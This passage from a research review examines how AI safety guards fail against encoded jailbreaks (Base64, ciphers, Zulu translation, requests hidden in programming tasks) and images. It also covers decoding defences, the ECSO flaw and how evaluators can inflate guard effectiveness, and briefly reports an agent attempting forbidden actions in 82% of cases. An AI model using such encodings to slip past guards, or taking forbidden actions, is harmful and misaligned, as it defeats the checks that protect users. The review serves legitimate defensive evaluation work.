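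The target model and the guard seem to differ mainly in how they respond to the introduction, which announces that the message is encoded. It reduced the target model's harm gap by 67 points but the guard's discrimination by only about 12, and the guard's drop might be zero. This could be because the target model has to act on the request and may treat the announcement as the start of a jailbreak, whereas the guard only has to label the request and may treat the announcement as more text. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

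The two kinds of system also behave differently when they can't read a message. A guard can return "safe" every time because it finds no harmful content, while the target model behind it appears to refuse every time. The target model can't usefully answer a message it can't decode, so it declines, repeats the message or says something irrelevant, and the judge counts all of these as refusals. In the target-model experiments, refusals were close to 100% on both arms for the encodings that no model could read.

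### Encoded requests in TRACE

Both of these studies come from overlapping teams, but an unrelated group found similar failures with many more guards. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on prompts, on the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and on the final answers. One part of their benchmark contains requests in ciphers and codes such as Base64. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of ten of the guards on prompts:

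| Guard | All prompts | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 48.4 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 39.9 | 0.0 |

An F1 of 0.0 is consistent with a constant "safe" verdict, but the guard might have flagged some harmless prompts. WildGuard's score of 0.0 agrees with its results in *Unread or Unenforced?*. PolyGuard was the best guard on prompts overall but one of the worst on encoded prompts, so the overall ranking would be a poor guide to performance on encoded text.

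The two sizes of ShieldGemma may also give a constant verdict on encoded text, but the opposite one. Their scores across all prompts differ by 11 points, yet on encoded requests their scores match to two decimal places for prompts, reasoning and answers, in English, in Chinese and in both combined. Wu and colleagues don't comment on the match. Apart from a copying error, the simplest explanation is that both guards flagged everything.

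If so, a guard that flags every encoded prompt scores 47.3, and only four of the other sixteen guards beat that score. Llama Guard 3 did best, beating it by less than 8 points. The F1 formula would also imply that only about 31% of the encoded prompts are labeled "unsafe", which would be surprising because the researchers took their attack prompts from a collection of unsafe requests. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode some of the messages. The confusion counts would show whether the guard flagged every prompt, and a check of the labels would show whether they are correct.

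Checking the answer instead of the request didn't solve the problem in this test. No guard scored above 42.4 F1 on final answers to encoded prompts, and ShieldGemma scored 40.1. Some of the answers may also have been encoded, and the guards received the encoded prompt alongside each answer.

The cipher results from Omni-UBench also match this pattern, since some models flagged none of the harmful requests and others flagged all of them. Across these studies, flagging everything and flagging nothing both seem common on ciphers, and which one occurs depends on the guard.

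### Decoding before classification

The most direct fix for a guard that can't read an encoding is to decode the message first. Yang and colleagues placed a decoding step in front of Llama Guard 3. This step first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu, which many guards handle badly, and if so translates it into English. Otherwise it tries every possible shift of the alphabet until a language detector recognises English.

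They also fine-tuned the guard on examples of jailbreaks. The complete system raised the share of harmful messages flagged from 3% to 99% for Base64, from 5% to 85% for alphabet shifts and from 33% to 76% for Zulu. To see what each part contributed, they tested four versions on all ten kinds of jailbreak, seven of which involved no encoding that the software could undo:

| Version | Harmful messages flagged |
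|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.7% |
| With decoding | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% |
| With both | 94.1% |

Each kind of jailbreak made up a tenth of the test. If decoding changed verdicts only on the three forms it was designed for, it must have raised the average share of those prompts flagged from about 13% to 75%. Llama Guard flagged 82% of the original unsafe prompts, so decoding alone restored most of the detections lost to encoding.

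The result for fine-tuning alone is harder to interpret. To reach 92.3% overall, the fine-tuned guard must have flagged at least 74% of the encoded and translated messages, even if it flagged every message in the other seven groups. It had no decoder, and before fine-tuning it had flagged almost nothing in Base64. The researchers had fine-tuned it only on jailbreaks labelled "unsafe", including examples in the same three forms. The guard may have learned to extract the meaning, but it may also have learned that text of this kind is always unsafe, in which case its verdict would still be constant, but "unsafe" instead of "safe".

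Testing the system on harmless messages in the same encodings would distinguish the two explanations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. They measured false alarms on 2,000 plain English prompts, where the rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.1%. They also did not test the system on any kind of jailbreak left out of its training.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap in its evidence. It decodes Base64, adds a marker to show that the text was decoded, and passes the result to a small classifier, which flagged all of the harmful Base64 prompts in their tests. Ahmed and colleagues report that encoded prompts otherwise look much like benign text to the classifier, so decoding is probably necessary. But recall on harmful prompts can't show whether the classifier responds to the decoded words or to the marker. In addition, their published rule for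 detecting Base64 matches any four consecutive characters that Base64 allows, so it would match most ordinary English words.

An attacker can also get around a decoder by choosing a scheme it doesn't handle or by combining several. A filter weaker than the model it protects may be unable to read messages that the model can.

Developers can instead train the guard on encoded text, both harmful and harmless. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small Russian and English guard this way, with distortions such as random symbols, Latin spelling of Russian words and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. They then tested it on 345 harmful and 450 benign Russian requests, each in its original form and eight distorted forms.

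The distortions raised the guard's false positive rate from 5% to 14% and the share of harmful requests it missed from 4% to 12%. Its discrimination fell from about 91 points to 74, so its verdicts were still far from constant. The highest false positive rate was 26%, for the wrong keyboard layout. Fourteen other guards also still separated distorted harmful requests from harmless ones, with discrimination of 51 to 80 points. However, these distortions are milder than ciphers, and the team wrote the test set itself.

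Oblakov and colleagues couldn't eliminate the trade-off between missing distorted harmful requests and blocking distorted harmless ones. Through six rounds of added training data and one change of training method, reducing one error repeatedly increased the other. Their guard is very small, so a larger one might do better.

Their experience also suggests how narrowly a guard can learn an encoding. An earlier version missed 68% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, even though it had been trained on that distortion. The training and test versions of the layout differed in how they handled a few letters. After the team aligned them and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 13%. The team also made other changes between the two versions of the guard, so fixing the mismatch may explain only part of the improvement.

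## When the model's own refusals cover for a blind guard

A guarded system can refuse a harmful request because the guard blocks it or because the target model declines to answer. Published refusal rates and attack success rates usually combine the two. A guard that labels every image "safe" can therefore seem to work well if the model behind it refuses most harmful images.

### Splitting the refusals

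In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of refusal. They count the guard's blocks by exact match with the gate's fixed refusal, and another language model judges which of the remaining responses are refusals. From these two counts,

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

For example, the researchers put WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B, an open model that accepts text and images, and sent it 100 harmful requests hidden inside programming tasks. The responses divided as follows:

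| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| The guard blocked the request | 28 |
| The model refused | 21 |
| The model refused but also gave harmful content | 13 |
| The model gave harmful content without refusing | 35 |
| Neither a refusal nor harmful | 3 |

The model refused 21 + 13 = 34 requests, so the guard's share of refusals is 28 / (28 + 34) = 45%. Someone who saw only the total of 62 might credit all of them to the guard.

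The attack success rate was 13 + 35 = 48%, compared with 57% for the same requests without a guard. The 28 blocks therefore prevented only about nine harmful responses, because most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. The guard's share measures only where the refusals came from, so a tester needs the run without a guard to measure how much harm the guard prevented.

The share also depends on whether the guard checks requests or answers. If it checks requests, its share includes blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway. A guard that checks answers receives the model's refusals and should pass them, so even a good one can have a low share.

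Anyone who runs the guard and knows its fixed refusal can easily count its blocks. Outsiders have to infer the blocks, which Hackett and Garraghan (2026) did with an F1 of 98% in *Behind the Refusal*. Counting doesn't work for defences that rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it, because they have no fixed refusal to look for.

Counting the model's refusals is harder. Some studies search for phrases like "I'm sorry", but Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, found that this method and a guard model agreed on whether a jailbreak had worked about as often as chance would predict. They could also make a model look safer by telling it to say "I'm sorry" after answering each question.

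The count of the model's refusals can even include some that the model didn't produce. Zhang and colleagues count empty responses as refusals, and Anthropic's content filter returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of one kind of encoded request sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. To calculate the guard's share, they avoided this problem by running open models on their own computers, with no vendor filter.

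### The same blind guard in front of two models

The researchers also ran their 100 harmful image requests on InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, another open model. They put each model behind WildGuard, which never receives the images, and behind GuardReasoner-VL, which does.

| Target model | Guard | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
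|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 1 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | WildGuard | 0 | 91 | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | GuardReasoner-VL | 98 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | WildGuard | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60% | 59% |

With InternVL3, the first system refused all 100 requests and the second refused 91. The model itself produced all 91 of the second system's refusals, but a developer comparing these totals would probably conclude that WildGuard was slightly weaker on images.

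Pixtral refuses far fewer harmful requests by itself, so a guard's blindness to images has a large effect on its attack success rate. WildGuard cut Pixtral's attack success from 45% to 0% on text but only from 60% to 59% on images. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, cut it from 45% to 9% on text and left it at 61% on images.

The text results also show why the guard's share should be reported with the attack success rates. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests for both models, so its share was 100%. Blocking them lowered attack success by 45 points on Pixtral but only 5 on InternVL3, which rarely complied even without the guard.

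One InternVL3 figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that the model refused 75 of the image requests with no guard. WildGuard passed every request unchanged, so this number should be close to the 91 refused in the WildGuard run. The difference may come from how the refusals were judged. Attack success was almost the same in the two runs (8% and 7%), so the comparison between the guards still holds.

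A model's refusals can also depend on whether an image is attached at all. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image clearly made models refuse more readily in 10 of 22 settings and less readily in 7. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without a defence, attaching an unrelated image raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 20% to 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 3% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

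Some developers have trained or instructed models in ways that produce this behaviour. Guo and colleagues examined defences that had cut attack success on one set of image jailbreaks from about 90% to 0%, and found that the defended models often refused even to describe safe images. A blind guard in front of such a model would look nearly perfect in a test with only harmful images.

### What the guard receives in a test

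Evaluators can also change the guard's share by accident. When a test uses encoded requests, they must choose whether to give the guard the encoded message or the plain request it came from. Zhang and colleagues tried both with WildGuard, using two target models and two encodings. One encoding hides the request in a programming task, and the other rewrites it as a logic problem.

The table shows the ranges across these tests, with the image results for comparison.

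| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 7–59% |
| The encoded message, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the encoded message | 98 | About 1 | 99% | 1% |

All three settings used the same guard, and a typical results table would describe them identically. A reader who saw attack success fall to 1% would naturally conclude that WildGuard is very good at detecting encoded attacks.

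The third setting can't occur in deployment, because an attacker sends only the encoded message. The plain request exists only in the attacker's notes or the benchmark's files. A guard that receives the plain request doesn't have to decode anything, so this setting measures how well the guard handles ordinary English.

Testing the guard on the plain request instead of the message as sent greatly exaggerates how much it helps. WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points on the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points on the message as sent. Three of the four reductions on the message as sent were statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

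The researchers decided to split the refusals only after collecting their first results, which made it more likely that they would find a striking pattern by chance. They then wrote down their predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of responses, and the predictions held. When they repeated the encoded tests in full, they again got 28 to 30 blocks for the message as sent and 98 for the plain request.

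This choice made little difference to SemanticSmooth, the majority-vote defence mentioned earlier. It cut attack success on InternVL3 from 57% to 2 or 3% for requests hidden in programming tasks, whichever version its internal judge received. Most of its protection comes from rewriting the message, and it always rewrites the encoded version.

The way test software stores its data makes the mistake easy. Zhang and colleagues read the released code of four other test programs and of a widely used collection of image jailbreaks. Each record in the collection holds the plain request and the attacker's text side by side, without marking which is which. One program also stores both versions, but its defence never uses the plain one. The mistake can't occur in another program because its defence checks only the model's answers. A third keeps the two versions in separate, documented fields, as the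 researchers recommend.

The audit found no published result that the mistake had inflated. The only confirmed example comes from the auditors' own tests, so the audit is good evidence that the mistake is easy to make, but not that it is common.

### A defence that any attached image switches on

That example involves ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, designed it after finding that several models gave harmful answers to most malicious questions when a picture was attached, but almost never when they removed the picture. ECSO works in four steps:

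1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image in words.
4. The model answers again using the description instead of the image, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

In Gou and colleagues' tests on a set of harmful pictures with captions, this raised one model's share of harmless answers by about 38 percentage points, to 86%.

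In the version of ECSO that Zhang and colleagues tested, the last three steps run only if the request includes an image. A text-only request always gets the model's first answer, however harmful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each of the 100 answers to encoded text requests was the same, character for character, with and without ECSO. On text-only requests, ECSO therefore behaves like a guard that always returns "safe".

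Attaching an image switches the check on, whatever the image shows. When the researchers attached a picture of an unrelated caption to the same encoded requests, attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68% to 5%. On another Gemini model, a plain white image worked about as well as the caption. Neither image contained information about the request, so ECSO couldn't have detected anything harmful in them.

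When ECSO's check runs, its verdict isn't constant, since the model passes some of its answers and rejects others. But whether the check runs depends only on whether the input includes an image, which the attacker controls. This is less of a flaw in ECSO's original role, protecting models against harmful requests that come with pictures.

The large drop in attack success was also misleading, because ECSO's later steps had received the plain request. When the researchers gave those steps the encoded message, the reduction shrank from 63 points to 3 and was not statistically significant. Across seven combinations of model and encoding, the reductions ranged from 24 to 63 points with the plain request. With the encoded message, only three of the seven reductions were significant, at 15 to 27 points.

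To find out where the extra reduction came from, they gave the plain request to one step at a time. Giving it to the harm check in step 2, which they had expected to matter most, changed attack success by at most 4 points in either direction. For requests hidden in programming tasks, giving it only to step 4, which produces the final answer, lowered attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. This had no significant effect for the logic problems, where the plain request made less difference overall.

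In the programming tests, the final prompt to the model contained the plain request in place of the attack. The model refused an openly harmful question, as it was trained to do, and the refusal was counted as ECSO's success.

### Does only the whole system's safety matter?

A developer could object that it doesn't matter which component refuses a harmful request, because users and victims are affected by what the system does, and a refused request has caused no harm. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* makes the related argument that safety depends largely on the context in which people deploy a model and can rarely be assessed from the model alone.

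The objection is right about a system that never changes. InternVL3 behind WildGuard gave harmful answers to 7% of the image requests, and that figure is correct even though WildGuard did nothing to lower it.

A blind guard becomes a problem when the developer replaces the model. Suppose a team runs InternVL3 behind WildGuard and later switches to Pixtral. Based on Zhang and colleagues' results, attack success on images would rise from 7% to 59%, while WildGuard's verdicts would stay the same. With GuardReasoner-VL, the same switch would raise attack success only from 0% to 2%.

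The original system's refusal rate would not have warned the team of this, but the guard's share of 0% on images would have. The team should repeat the whole test after the switch, which would show that the system had become unsafe, but not that the guard had never worked on images.

Developers don't always choose when the model changes. Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash before Zhang and colleagues could finish testing it. They also report that the safety behaviour of the commercial models changed measurably during the study. When they repeated 18 tests on different days with the same settings, attack success varied by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. A new jailbreak could have a similar effect to replacing the model, by making it answer requests it used to refuse.

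Developers usually add a guard as a second protection in case the first fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this principle, defence in depth, as using several protections so that the system can stay safe if some fail. If the guard is blind in a channel, the system has only one protection there, though its developer may believe it has two.

Whole-system results can hide a weak model as well as a blind guard. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent based on Llama 3.1 that attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases in one set of tests. Only 41% took effect, because outside checks stopped the rest. Counting only the completed actions would have underestimated how often the model misbehaved and how much the system depended on those checks.

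The objection is also right that testing components separately can't replace testing the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Based on which harmful requests got past every safeguard when each was tested alone, they would have expected 47% to get past all six together, but 57% did.

Together, the safeguards also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. With a seventh safeguard added, the complete system refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, so a combination can cause refusals that none of them causes alone. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, similarly found that the accuracy of a single check on an agent's actions doesn't predict how much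 it adds to a set of checks.

A high block rate doesn't prove that a safeguard is useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study with Llama-2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. One safeguard, a probe, blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded with or without it. It had mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed could detect this only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard.

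A very cautious model can make safeguards almost impossible to compare. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded on only about 15 of 100 harmful requests to Llama-2, and the model refused half of the matched harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest checking for this first with two quick runs without safeguards, one of attacks and one of harmless requests. A team whose model refuses nearly everything can still measure what its guard adds by also testing the guard in front of a more compliant model, as in the Pixtral tests of WildGuard.
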